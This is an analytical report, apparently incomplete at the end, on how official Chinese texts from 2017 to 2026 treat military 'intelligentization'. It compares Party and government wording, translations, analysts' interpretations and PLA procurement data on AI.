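# Official Chinese statements on intelligentized warfare, from Xi's 2017 congress report to the 2027 military goal

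## What does "intelligentization" mean, and which Chinese documents carry authority?

Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the Chinese Communist Party's word for building artificial intelligence and related technologies into the weapons, command and support of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, included the idea in his report to the Party congress in October 2017. The government's defence white paper of July 2019 contained a sentence on future "intelligent" warfare. In autumn 2020 the Party leadership told the PLA to pursue intelligentization together with two older programmes, and announced a military goal for the PLA's hundredth anniversary on 1 August 2027. These texts cover AI and war only briefly, often in a clause or a single sentence. Chinese officers and engineers have written far more on the subject, but their writings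 carry far less authority and are easily confused with the official texts.

### The Party's army and its documents

The PLA is the army of the Party rather than of the Chinese state, and it takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Ministry of National Defense handles foreign military contacts and the press but commands no troops. The commission had seven members after the 2022 congress. Purges have since left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, so in practice Xi now makes the commission's decisions. A plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, promoted Zhang to the Politburo on 29 October 2026, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), carried by ABC News.

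The commission publishes little about China's actual military strategy, which consists of "military strategic guidelines". Taylor Fravel explained in China Brief's *China's New Military Strategy* (2015) that the commission usually adopts these guidelines at meetings it rarely publicises, on the basis of a speech it may never release. The speech that Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, gave in January 1993 did not appear openly until 2006. Specialists sometimes disagree even on dates. Fravel wrote that "informationization" entered the guidelines in June 2004, while Dean Cheng, in testimony to a US congressional commission (USCC's *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be*), gave the date as 2002.

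Outsiders therefore work from what the Party and government do publish, and need a way to weigh it. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) studied how Beijing signals before it uses force, and ranked Chinese statements by who issues them. The general secretary outranks a Politburo member, who outranks a provincial chief, and a formal ministry statement outranks a spokesman's answer at a routine briefing. They designed the ranking for diplomatic crises, but the principle also applies to texts on military modernization, where it gives roughly this order, from most to least authoritative.

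| Kind of text | Who issues it | For whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress report | The outgoing Central Committee; the general secretary delivers it | The whole Party | Xi's report, October 2017 |
| Plenum proposal for a five-year plan | The Central Committee | Party and government planners | Proposal published in November 2020 |
| Five-year plan outline | The government drafts it and the legislature approves it | Ministries, provinces, state firms | Outline of March 2021 |
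| Defence white paper | The State Council Information Office | Foreigners as well as Chinese readers | *China's National Defense in the New Era*, July 2019 |
| Ministry press conference | The defence ministry's spokesman | Journalists | Briefing of 26 November 2020 |
| *PLA Daily* article | The army newspaper, or a contributor who signs | Officers and soldiers | Article of 1 December 2020 on the three programmes |
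| Individual officer's essay | The author alone | Other specialists | A colonel's article in a Hungarian military journal, 2023 |

The congress report carries the most authority because of how the Party writes it. Center for Strategic Translation's *The National Congress of the Communist Party of China* explains that drafting often takes a year and that hundreds of senior officials comment on the passages that touch their own work. Later plans and policies must be based on the finished report. Because priorities shift through small changes of wording, one new adjective in the report can matter more than a book by a colonel. These changes are so small that Party experts write guides to them for other Party members, as Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* points out.

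The authority of white papers is harder to judge. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, saw the 2019 paper as an attempt to reassure the world of China's peaceful intentions (CNAS's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019)), and elsewhere described its purposes as signalling and propaganda (China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*). She also noted that military writings not meant for foreigners often cast the United States as a powerful adversary, while the white paper only implies it. That is a reason to distrust the paper's tone, but not to dismiss it, because white papers in both 2004 and 2015 gave the public its first confirmation that the commission had changed its strategy.

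Newspapers need the most careful reading. According to Godwin and Miller, only editorials and "commentator articles" in *PLA Daily* represent the newspaper as an institution, and even these rank a step or more below their equivalents in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee. Pieces signed by individual scholars or Party members carry less weight than commentary a committee has produced or approved, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) also explains. But a senior leader's signature can give an article more weight. General Xu Qiliang was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and a Politburo member when he wrote about intelligentization in *People's Daily* in November 2020, so his article counts as a leader's statement. For military books, an editorial committee is a sign of authority. In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis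 passes on the advice that authoritative volumes tend to have principal editors and departments that coordinated the text, while less authoritative ones have named authors.

### Three "-izations" and one ship

Mechanization (机械化) means equipping forces with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and guns. According to General Xu's account, translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, it was the PLA's main aim from the 1950s. Informatization (信息化), the linking of forces through sensors, computers and networks, became an additional aim in the 1990s. Intelligentization adds software that does part of the perceiving and deciding.

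A strike on a hostile warship sailing among merchant ships 300 kilometres offshore illustrates the difference. A 2021 PLA Daily article divided precision strikes into four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, hitting it, and assessing the result.

A mechanized force attacks a ship with machines that work mostly separately from one another. The crew of a patrol aircraft sees the ship and radios its position. Bombers or torpedo boats set out for that position, find the ship again by eye and radar, and attack. If the ship has moved forty kilometres in the meantime, they may never see it. The force's effectiveness depends on the speed, range and firepower of its machines.

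In an informatized force, satellites, radar aircraft and shore stations share information through one network. A launcher can use coordinates from that network to fire at a ship its crew has never seen, and the missile takes corrections in flight. People are then the slow part of the process, because operators have to tell the warship from the freighters on their screens, and a staff has to choose a weapon and pass the order.

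An intelligentized force gives much of that sorting and choosing to software. Many drones fill gaps in other sensors' coverage. Algorithms compare the drones' images and signals with other sources, identify the warship and predict where it is going. The system then proposes a weapon and a time to strike for an officer to approve. Chinese writers have described parts of this process. The 2021 article describes drone scouts and the prediction of a target's movements. A 2019 commentary in *China National Defense Daily*, summarised in Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), starts from the danger of losing a crewed early-warning aircraft. It describes drones tracking enemy ships alongside such aircraft, acting as electronic decoys, and relaying guidance to long-range missiles from high altitude.

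Intelligentization still depends on mechanization and informatization. A missile with a poor engine falls short however good its targeting software is, and the software gets no data if the link breaks. Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, also argued that each stage produced the next (Wang (2024), in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization*). In his account, the mechanized age produced the computer, which then helped machinery overcome limits it could not have overcome alone. The information age produced AI, which Wang expects to help networks overcome the limits they have reached. This is the thinking behind "integrated development", the Party's policy since 2020 of pursuing all three at once.

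### A "form of war"

The three words reflect a theory of history among Chinese military writers, who hold that every period has its "form of war" (战争形态). A contributor to PLA Daily (2019) defined the term as a historical stage of warfare marked chiefly by the technology of the main weapons. A form of war has three components: equipment, how forces organise, and how they fight. The last two follow from the equipment. A new form of war exists once all three have changed in kind, one after another. The usual sequence runs from cold weapons (swords and spears) through hot weapons (gunpowder) to mechanized and then informatized war.

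Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, whom Iida cites, tied the sequence to economics. In his account, handcraft economies produced wars of spears and swords, industrial economies produced wars of tanks and aircraft, and an economy in which AI takes over calculation from the human brain will produce intelligentized war. The argument clearly draws on Marx. Real wars follow the sequence less neatly. The *PLA Daily* article of December 2020 described Syria as a place where pickup trucks, stealth aircraft, homemade rockets and cruise missiles were all used at once, and where mechanized, informatized and early intelligentized war overlapped.

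The theory matters because China's military strategy depends on it. Each guideline names the kind of war the PLA must prepare for, and Fravel identified a change in the form of war and a new threat as the two most likely reasons for the commission to issue a new one. By 1993 the Gulf War had persuaded the leadership that future wars would be high-technology ones. The 2015 white paper revealed a subtler revision. The PLA had been preparing to win "local wars under the conditions of informationization" and would now prepare to win "informationized local wars". The two phrases differ by four characters in Chinese, but a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, called the revision a qualitative change.

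An official finding that war has become intelligentized would therefore be grounds for a new strategy. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, December 2024), written at a defence institute in Taiwan, still gave the guideline as winning informatized war and treated a switch to intelligentized war as something the PLA might do later. PLA authors disagree on whether a new form of war has arrived. Some describe a revolution on the scale of gunpowder or steam, but Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. The contributor who defined the term in 2019 leaned toward the latter view, seeing war as moving into an advanced stage of the informatized form, with intelligentized features growing clearer. Iida attributed the split partly to different expectations about AI. Those who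 think it will soon match or surpass human intelligence see a new form of war, while those who expect a slowly improving assistant see a continuation of the existing one.

### What the theorists expect

Most of what foreigners read about how China would use AI in a future war comes from authors like these. Iida surveyed their articles, mostly from 2018 to early 2020 and many from *PLA Daily*, and found no author who thought AI would be of little importance.

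They expect command to change most deeply. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors described a "command brain" (指挥大脑) in which officer and machine decide together, whereas today's computers only give the officer information. The usual argument for it is speed. Dong Jianmin reasoned that people cannot absorb battlefield data as fast as it changes, so a commander working alone will decide too late. Writers disagree about how much to hand over to machines. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science would let AI command air defence, missile defence and network defence, except where the politics are sensitive or the setting is complex. They would also let it do part of campaign planning, but humans would still decide when to start and end fighting and would control weapons that can kill on a large scale. Li Minghai, by contrast, foresaw networks that might one day make strategic decisions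 with no human involved. The vocabulary is not settled either. Iida found three Chinese phrases for joint decisions by people and machines.

The theorists place machines at the front and people behind them. Li Fenglei, who works at a state missile company, expected humans to keep control of strategy and campaign command while unmanned systems did the fighting. Lan Shunzheng, a think-tank researcher, described swarms of dozens to thousands of cheap drones that keep operating after losses and force the enemy to spend heavily on defence. Several authors add the "cognitive domain", meaning the judgement and will of enemy commanders, as a separate target.

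This detail comes from the bottom two rows of the table, not from the leadership texts. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, calls such writings "not authoritative", including a prediction that *Star Wars* will become reality. They are good evidence of what PLA officers and engineers discuss in print, but weak evidence of what Xi or the commission has decided, especially where they contradict each other.

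### A term that vanishes in English

The Chinese terms 机械化 (mechanization), 信息化 (informatization) and 智能化 (intelligentization) all end in 化, which works like "-ize" or "-ization", so each names a process of conversion. The shared ending is obvious in Chinese, but English versions obscure it. The official translation of the 2017 congress report uses "IT application" for 信息化. For 智能化, official English normally uses "intelligent", which sounds like praise, and occasionally "smart". Masaaki Yatsuzuka of NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, quoted the official phrases in 2019: an "intelligent military" in Xi's report and "intelligent warfare" in the white paper.

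Analysts who want to keep the term visible write "intelligentized", as Kania in China Brief did for the same sentence of the white paper. Others differ. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), at the American research organisation CNA, kept "intelligent warfare", as did a PLA colonel writing in English (Liu (2023), in *The New Evolution of Warfare*), while the PLA university journal that published Wang's article uses "intelligentization". Even specialists make mistakes, as in the introduction to Iida's English text, where the characters for intelligentized war, 智能化战争, appear beside the words "informatized warfare". The 2019 white paper also lists "intelligent" among weapon trends, between "long-range precision" and "stealthy", where it looks like one more adjective, although the Chinese word is again 智能化.

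## What do the 2017 congress report and the 2019 white paper say?

In his October 2017 congress report, Xi Jinping called for intelligentization in nine characters, 加快军事智能化发展. The official English translation, which the Washington think tank CSIS publishes alongside the Chinese, is "speed up development of intelligent military". A closer translation is "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The verb "accelerate" implies that something had already begun, but Xi did not explain what.

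The clause on intelligentization comes in part X of the report, on the armed forces, in a paragraph that opens "A military is built to fight" and then lists ways to prepare for war. Xi asked for preparations in every strategic direction, new kinds of combat and support units, training under combat conditions, more use of military strength, intelligentization and better joint operations, in that order. The clause gets no special emphasis. Part X does not define intelligentization or mention artificial intelligence by name. Xi spoke only of adapting to "a new global military revolution" and did not announce a new form of war.

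The next item in Xi's list is joint operations "based on the network information system" (网络信息体系). Elsa Kania in China Brief translates the final word, 体系, as "system of systems", meaning a whole made of systems that could each work alone. Here the parts are the sensors, command posts and weapons of the different services, joined by the kind of shared network that informatization was meant to build. So Xi based joint operations on this older programme and put intelligentization beside it, without saying how the two were connected.

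Two paragraphs earlier, Xi had promised that the PLA would basically achieve mechanization and make major progress on informatization by 2020. He also set broader goals for 2035 and the middle of the century. He gave no date for intelligentization, saying only that it should come faster.

### The cabinet's AI plan of July 2017

Three months before the congress, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing AI that covered defence in more detail than Xi would. According to Masaaki Yatsuzuka's summary for NIDS, the State Council wanted AI technology to pass between military and civilian use, and the new generation of AI to become a strong support for command and control, military simulation and defence equipment. The cabinet could direct ministries, laboratories and state companies towards military work, but it could not direct the PLA, which answers to the Party.

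Civilian planners also set numerical targets with deadlines. A 2017 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the state programme for producing advanced technology at home, called for domestic suppliers to provide over 60% of core information equipment in the "intelligence" field by 2025. State industry was already demonstrating drone swarms. Exhibitors at the 2016 Zhuhai air show unveiled a swarm of 67 drones, and by July 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together.

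The phrase "intelligentized warfare" had only begun to appear in Chinese journals and newspapers around 2017, and Yatsuzuka found that the debate suddenly became active after Xi's speech. In December 2017 a commentator in *PLA Daily* warned that the push towards such warfare was speeding up abroad, citing an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian plan of 2014 for military robots. Chinese writers often point to such American and Russian precedents, and Yatsuzuka concluded that China had been following trends set by others. Xi's clause probably encouraged the debate because its place in a congress report made the topic safe and even useful for an officer to write about. There was almost nothing in the clause for those officers to interpret, which may be why their articles differ so much.

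### "On the horizon"

On 24 July 2019, the State Council Information Office published *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), in which official language moved from an intelligentized military to intelligentized war. The white paper, the first on defence in four years, ran to 27,000 Chinese characters, according to *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. Its passage on AI and the form of war is one paragraph under the heading "Global Military Competition Is Intensifying".

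The 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says that armed forces are adopting AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things more quickly, and that weapons are becoming more precise at long range, more intelligent, stealthier and less dependent on crews. In the official English, it then says that "War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" and, in a separate clause, that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". This sentence is often misquoted as saying that war is evolving towards intelligentized warfare. The PLA had been preparing for informationized war since well before Xi took power.

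The white paper's Chinese text is somewhat stronger than the official English translation. This table compares the official translation of several phrases with a more literal one.

| Chinese | Official English | More literal version |
|---|---|---|
| 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变 | "War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" | The form of war is evolving at an accelerating pace towards informatized war |
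| 智能化战争初现端倪 | "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" | The first signs of intelligentized war are appearing |
| 技术突袭 | "technology surprise" | Technological surprise attack |
| 与国家安全需求相比差距还很大 | "Greater efforts have to be invested in military modernization" | Compared with the needs of national security, the gap is still very large |

The official English translation leaves out 加速, "accelerating", and makes intelligentized war seem further off than the Chinese does. 端倪 means a clue or first trace, so 初现端倪 describes signs that have just become visible, whereas something "on the horizon" has yet to arrive. In the Japanese version of Yatsuzuka's commentary, from NIDS, the beginnings of intelligentized war "can be seen" (端緒が見られる), while the English version repeats the official "on the horizon". Kania's own translation, in The Diplomat, restores the acceleration but still places intelligentized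 war on the horizon.

Even so, the Chinese text does not support the misquotation, because the change it describes as accelerating is still the change to informatized war. There is also no evidence that anyone softened the English on purpose. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who served as an army attaché in Beijing, explained in *Steady as She Goes* (2019) that different organisations draft different chapters of a white paper before officials vet the whole, which can leave mistakes and inconsistencies, sometimes in the English translation.

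### What came from 2015

Half of the 2019 white paper's famous sentence was already in the previous white paper, *China's Military Strategy* (May 2015), whose official English described the form of war as "accelerating its evolution to informationization". The 2019 translators left out the acceleration, so a reader who compared only the English versions might conclude that the change had slowed down. The list of weapon trends was not new either. *China's Defense White Paper Means Only One Thing* (Erickson, 2019) quotes the 2015 version, which calls the weapons "smart" where the 2019 English has "intelligent".

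Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, considered the 2015 paper by far the more original of the two. It was the first Chinese white paper about strategy, and it explained the guideline the leadership adopted in summer 2014, on winning informatized local wars. By his count, this was the ninth guideline since 1956. The largest changes concerned the sea. The paper told the PLA to abandon the traditional belief that land matters more than sea, and added "far seas protection" to the navy's existing task of defending nearby waters.

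The 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, already described a worldwide revolution in military affairs "proceeding to a new stage" and said that changes in weapons and in war itself posed "new and severe challenges to China's military security". Kania linked part of this anxiety to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort launched in late 2014 to preserve the American lead through new technology, which Chinese strategists followed closely. The 2019 white paper kept the anxiety and the forecast of informatized war, and added a list of technologies headed by AI and the nine characters on intelligentized war.

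### A PLA that "still lags far behind"

Directly after the sentence on war, the white paper gives an unusually frank assessment of the PLA. It credits the PLA with "great progress", then lists its weaknesses. Mechanization was still incomplete, less than eighteen months before Xi's deadline, and informatization urgently needed improvement. China risked "technology surprise" and a widening generation gap in technology. The PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

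The Chinese is again blunter than the English. 突袭 means a raid or surprise attack, so the fear is that an enemy will strike with technology the PLA cannot counter. The Chinese text also includes two admissions that the gap "is still very large" (差距还很大), one relative to the needs of national security and the other to the world's advanced militaries. The translators kept the comparison with other militaries but turned the one with security needs into a call for greater effort.

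According to Blasko, no earlier white paper had specifically identified the gap between the PLA and the leading militaries. He thought the assessment agreed with what Chinese-language media often publish about the PLA's shortcomings, although the media are harsher. That is a good reason to take it seriously, since the white paper gave foreigners roughly the same account that Chinese readers had already heard. The assessment also helped justify a larger defence budget. Elsewhere, the white paper describes a "wide gap" between China's defence spending and its requirements. Equipment already took more than 40% of the defence budget in 2017, or about $62 billion out of $151 billion.

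The white paper's instructions to the PLA, in the next chapter, are consistent with that diagnosis. The paper calls for the "integrated development of mechanization and informationization" (推动机械化信息化融合发展) and, in a separate clause, for faster intelligentization, so only the two older programmes were to be developed together. The clause on intelligentization exactly repeats Xi's nine characters from 2017. The paper also repeats the 2020 target for mechanization almost word for word, and again gives no date for intelligentization.

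Kania read more into these lines. She argued in The Diplomat that the PLA would have to pursue all three programmes at once, because some of its units were much more modern than others, and that informatization could lay the foundation for intelligentization. This was a sensible view of the PLA's situation, but the 2019 white paper did not go that far. The Party adopted a three-way formula the following year.

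### How new was it?

Kania and Yatsuzuka both thought Chinese military doctrine was beginning to change. Kania thought Chinese planners expected AI and the other new technologies to create a new form of war, and that intelligentization would be "the next thrust of Chinese military modernization". Yatsuzuka thought the phrase could appear in a white paper only if the PLA had reached "a certain level of consensus to prepare for intelligent warfare". He also noticed that references to a "military strategic guideline for a New Era" had begun to appear in *PLA Daily* around January 2019. He suggested that the Central Military Commission might have adopted a new strategy around then, apparently with intelligentized war in mind.

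Some of this goes beyond the evidence. If officials vet white papers as Blasko described, the phrase shows only that no powerful office objected to it, not that officials agreed to prepare for such a war. Yatsuzuka admitted that he could not tell how far the PLA had got in distinguishing intelligentized from informatized war. He also named the Strategic Support Force as the core organisation for intelligentized war. The PLA created this force at the end of 2015, and it handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. The lines he quoted about it from the white paper concern the testing of new technology and "new-type combat forces", and do not mention AI.

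Erickson was far less impressed. He wrote that four years was a long wait for a document that "generally restates what experts ...", and he recommended the Pentagon's reports to anyone who wanted details of the PLA. He found new strategic thinking in the 2015 paper but mostly implementation and justification in the 2019 one. He thought the biggest change was the harsher tone, which led him to warn of "trouble ahead". He allowed that analysts like Kania would always find "nuances at the margins". He did not discuss the sentence on intelligentized war, so his verdict on the whole paper applies to it only indirectly. Others who read the whole paper also saw continuity. Blasko found no fundamental change in military strategy, and the Berlin think tank MERICS called the paper "entirely consistent" with what Xi had told the congress in 2017.

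Fravel and Wuthnow (2022), in *China’s military strategy for a ‘new era’*, confirmed Yatsuzuka's claim that there was a new strategy, which the Central Military Commission had adopted in 2019. But they judged it consistent with the past. They attributed its adoption to Xi's consolidation of power, growing threats from the United States and Taiwan, and the PLA's new structure, and did not list a new form of war among the reasons. They concluded that the leadership wanted the PLA to concentrate on "the necessary and the achievable". Fravel and Wuthnow also thought that rapid modernization and new operational concepts might still bring a larger change.

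Kania's position was close to this. In a footnote to her China Brief article she wrote that the guidelines might be revised "someday" for intelligentized wars, so she did not think this had happened yet. The case for continuity in strategy is therefore stronger, and the disputed sentence supports it, because the white paper still named informatized war as the form that war was moving towards. But Erickson's dismissal overlooks the fact that, after July 2019, Chinese officers writing about intelligentized war could cite their government. Specialists had already known about those officers' writing for about two years.

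## What did the 2020 formula change, and has it been carried out?

The 2019 white paper called for the PLA to develop mechanization and informatization together, and covered intelligentization in a separate clause. In 2020 the Party joined all three in one phrase, 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展 ("accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization"). In the Chinese text, the drafters only replaced "promote" with "accelerate" and inserted three characters, 智能化 ("intelligentization"). This addition gave the PLA a policy reason to work on AI without waiting for its older programmes to finish.

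### From Xi's speech to the five-year plan

*中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究*, a Taiwanese military study by 莊, 陳 and 徐, dates the formula to a speech by Xi on 30 July 2020. He was presiding over a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. The session's subject was military modernization, as Xinhua reported in *Xi stresses modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020). According to the newsletter Pekingnology, this was the first speech in which Xi made intelligentization one of the PLA's guidelines, a step beyond the clause in his 2017 congress report.

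The plenum of 26–29 October then approved a proposal for the 2021–2025 five-year plan, which also contained the new goal for the PLA's centenary in 2027. Xinhua released the full text on 3 November. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has sixty numbered paragraphs, of which two concern the armed forces. The formula appears in the introduction to those two paragraphs. The first of them also calls for faster development of "intelligentized weapons and equipment", a more concrete request than anything in the 2017 or 2019 texts. The plan outline that the legislature approved in March 2021, about eight months after Xi's speech, repeated both the formula and the call for these weapons.

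Readers of English could easily have missed the change. Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) describes the Party as building a "mechanized, informationized and smart military". This wording omits 融合 ("integrated"), which was the point of the policy.

### Why all three at once?

General Xu Qiliang gave the most authoritative explanation in his *People's Daily* article of 26 November 2020. He wrote that mechanization is the base (基础), informatization leads (主导) and intelligentization is the direction (方向). He described intelligent military systems as only beginning to emerge around the world. He argued that the PLA should stop pursuing the three one after another and pursue them together, and that the push for AI should itself improve machines and networks. In *Chinese general*, a *China Daily* report on Xu's views, Zhao (2020) put the three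 aims more plainly as better hardware, stronger information capabilities and wide use of intelligent technologies.

In the earlier example of a strike on a warship sailing among freighters, a navy that followed the programmes in order would connect every radar, satellite and launcher before training software to tell warships from merchant ships. Under the 2020 policy, it trains the software while building the network, so engineers can design the network to carry the data the software will need. The policy also suits the unevenly equipped force that Kania described in 2019. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) quotes Dean Cheng's observation that some PLA units already had data links and various drones while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns.

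Xu's wording still left informatization in the lead, which fits a military strategy that was still about winning informatized wars. *Pekingnology* called the formula a once-in-a-generation change. That fairly describes the slogan, since the PLA had last added an "-ization" in the 1990s, but Xu's ranking suggests a more modest change in priorities. Analysts still describe the programmes as stages. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* calls them "three successive but often overlapping phases", which describes well how they arose but understates what the Party has asked for since 2020.

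On the day Xu's article appeared, the defence ministry's spokesman called the building of an intelligent military system "a major trend in world military development" and said China had to seize the initiative. This was an argument for moving quickly, and it would have supported a separate AI programme equally well.

*PLA Daily* came closer to explaining the combination in its article of 1 December. One of its arguments was that three kinds of warfare overlapped in Syria. It described the American and Russian forces there as highly informatized and moving towards intelligentization, the Syrian and Turkish armies as well mechanized, and the opposition as barely mechanized at all. This description of the war is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for the policy, because the presence of several armies at different levels on one battlefield does not mean that a single army should work on all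 three levels at once.

The newspaper's better argument was that machines had become so complex that people struggled to design and control them, while networks were producing more data, true and false, than anyone could turn into useful information. More machines and networks would worsen both problems, so the article proposed using AI to ease them. It said unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles would advance in steps from direct human operation, through human assistance and human authorisation, to full autonomy, and finally to machines that adapt by themselves. Intelligentization would also let the PLA get more out of equipment it already has, since it could refit some old platforms for remote control and operate them alongside crewed ones.

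### "Basically" mechanized, barely intelligentized

At the same briefing on 26 November, the spokesman announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization (基本实现机械化). This was five weeks before Xi's deadline and sixteen months after the white paper described the task as unfinished. The ministry gave no measure outsiders could use to check the claim, and "basically" allows for a good deal of old equipment. The formula, published three weeks earlier, had called for accelerating mechanization along with informatization and intelligentization.

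Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, had been more candid on 8 November. He wrote, in an article translated by *Pekingnology*, that the PLA's intelligentization "has just started" and that its mechanization and informatization were "not sufficient". Wu worked at the academy's centre for political work and was writing under his own name, so his account carries no more authority than the ministry's. But he had no obvious reason to make the PLA look worse than it was, and his description agrees with the white paper's. He was encouraged that, in his view, China was less far behind in technology in this military revolution than in earlier ones led by the West.

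Wu cited the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which was then ending, as evidence that the revolution was coming. He called it a textbook example of drone warfare and suggested that the videos of drones destroying tanks and artillery one by one might be a sign of the intelligentized era. That is doubtful, because human crews flew Azerbaijan's best-known attack drone, the Turkish TB2, by remote control and chose its targets. In the PLA's own terms, this was effective, low-cost informatized warfare.

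### The wording from 2022 to 2026

In his report to the October 2022 Party congress, Xi kept the formula and also told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligentized warfare" (信息化智能化战争) and to speed up the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces. In 2019, only a white paper had mentioned intelligentized war. Now the phrase appeared in the Party's most authoritative kind of document, but as a subject for study and joined to the older term "informatized", and the report did not announce that the form of war had changed.

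The proposal that the plenum approved in October 2025 was more detailed. In CSET's translation, it calls for unmanned intelligent combat forces "and countermeasure capabilities for them", making it the first of these texts to treat such forces as a threat to China as well as an asset. The PLA is also to make better use of data and build an "intelligentized military system". The ministry's spokesman had used much the same phrase in 2020 to describe what other countries were doing, and the Party now used it as an instruction. The proposal also calls for upgrading traditional forces, so the older programmes continued.

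The government published the full plan outline on 13 March 2026. Marcrum (2026), in *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, found that the outline copies much of the proposal word for word, although it is twice as long. He argued that any differences should reflect a change in the Party's thinking, because the Central Committee issues the proposal. The lines on military AI did not change. In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the PLA is to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent forces and defences against them, and to develop "an intelligent military system".

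| Text | What it added on intelligentization |
|---|---|
| Congress report, October 2017 | A call to speed it up |
| Defence white paper, July 2019 | The first signs of intelligentized war |
| Plenum proposal, November 2020 | Integrated development with the two older programmes; intelligentized weapons and equipment |
| Plan outline, March 2021 | No new wording, but the formula became part of a state plan |
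| Congress report, October 2022 | Study of "informatized and intelligentized warfare"; unmanned intelligent forces |
| Plenum proposal, October 2025 | Defences against unmanned intelligent forces; use of data; an "intelligentized military system" |
| Plan outline, March 2026 | The same wording on AI; an easier route for civilian technology into the PLA |

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, six years to the day after his original speech, at another Politburo study session on the armed forces. He called for meeting the centenary goals and making "decisive progress" towards basic modernization, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

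The texts became more specific with each round, but none of them gives a date, a budget or a number for intelligentization.

### What the PLA has bought

Purchasing records are better evidence of execution than slogans, because they show units spending money. CSET has collected them twice on a large scale. *Harnessed Lightning* covers 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020, including 18,354 public contracts for equipment of every kind. CSET's researchers searched the contract titles for fourteen terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They found 523 matches and discarded 180 that had nothing to do with AI. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contracts. For the five main service branches alone, the share was about 5%.

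About a third of the 343 contracts concerned intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. The 205 contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data. Nearly all of this buying took place before the Party published the formula in November, so the study is most useful as a baseline, showing that the PLA was already buying AI in modest amounts when the leadership told it to integrate the three programmes.

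CSET also estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. This figure is less reliable than the contract counts. CSET multiplied the PLA's equipment budget, about $86 billion, by 1.9%, which is AI's share of the number of contracts. But AI software may well cost less than the average military purchase. At the average price, all 343 contracts would total only about $80 million. CSET called its estimate a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and contracts for finished products don't include research spending. Both points are reasonable, and they make it likely that the true figure is well above $80 million, but they don't establish that it is above $1.6 billion.

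The second collection covers the period after the formula. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 each, so the typical contract was about as small as in 2020. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the two years can be compared only from May to December. Over those months, the number of awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The number of awards therefore grew by about 20%, although the study reports 16%.

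CSET's two collections of AI contracts are too different to show how much purchasing grew under the new policy. CSET found about 43 contracts a month in 2020 and about 119 a month in 2023–24, but the 2020 study counted purchases by state companies as well as by the PLA and relied on keywords in titles. The later study used a language model to sort the notices, and its definition of AI included virtual reality, logistics systems and data processing. The growth within 2023 and 2024 is better evidence, and it is moderate. Both studies also miss classified purchases, and McFaul and his co-authors warned that their notices were a small fraction of Chinese military procurement and might not be representative.

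Requests for bids show more clearly what the PLA wants from AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 from the same two years and focused on command, surveillance and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for software to predict political events from news and social media, find ships and submarines, or help officers choose targets. The authors suspected that the PLA was especially interested in such aids because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. Most requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapon system. The authors could not tell whether any of the proposals had produced a system that worked or that units had adopted.

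These records show that intelligentization is under way in thousands of small projects, but no public evidence shows how much of it has reached combat units. One reform closely followed the official wording. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which Yatsuzuka had named as the core organisation for intelligentized war, and created an Information Support Force to develop the "network information system" mentioned in the congress reports. The new force belongs mainly to informatization, the programme Xu had put in the lead.

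### State companies and newcomers

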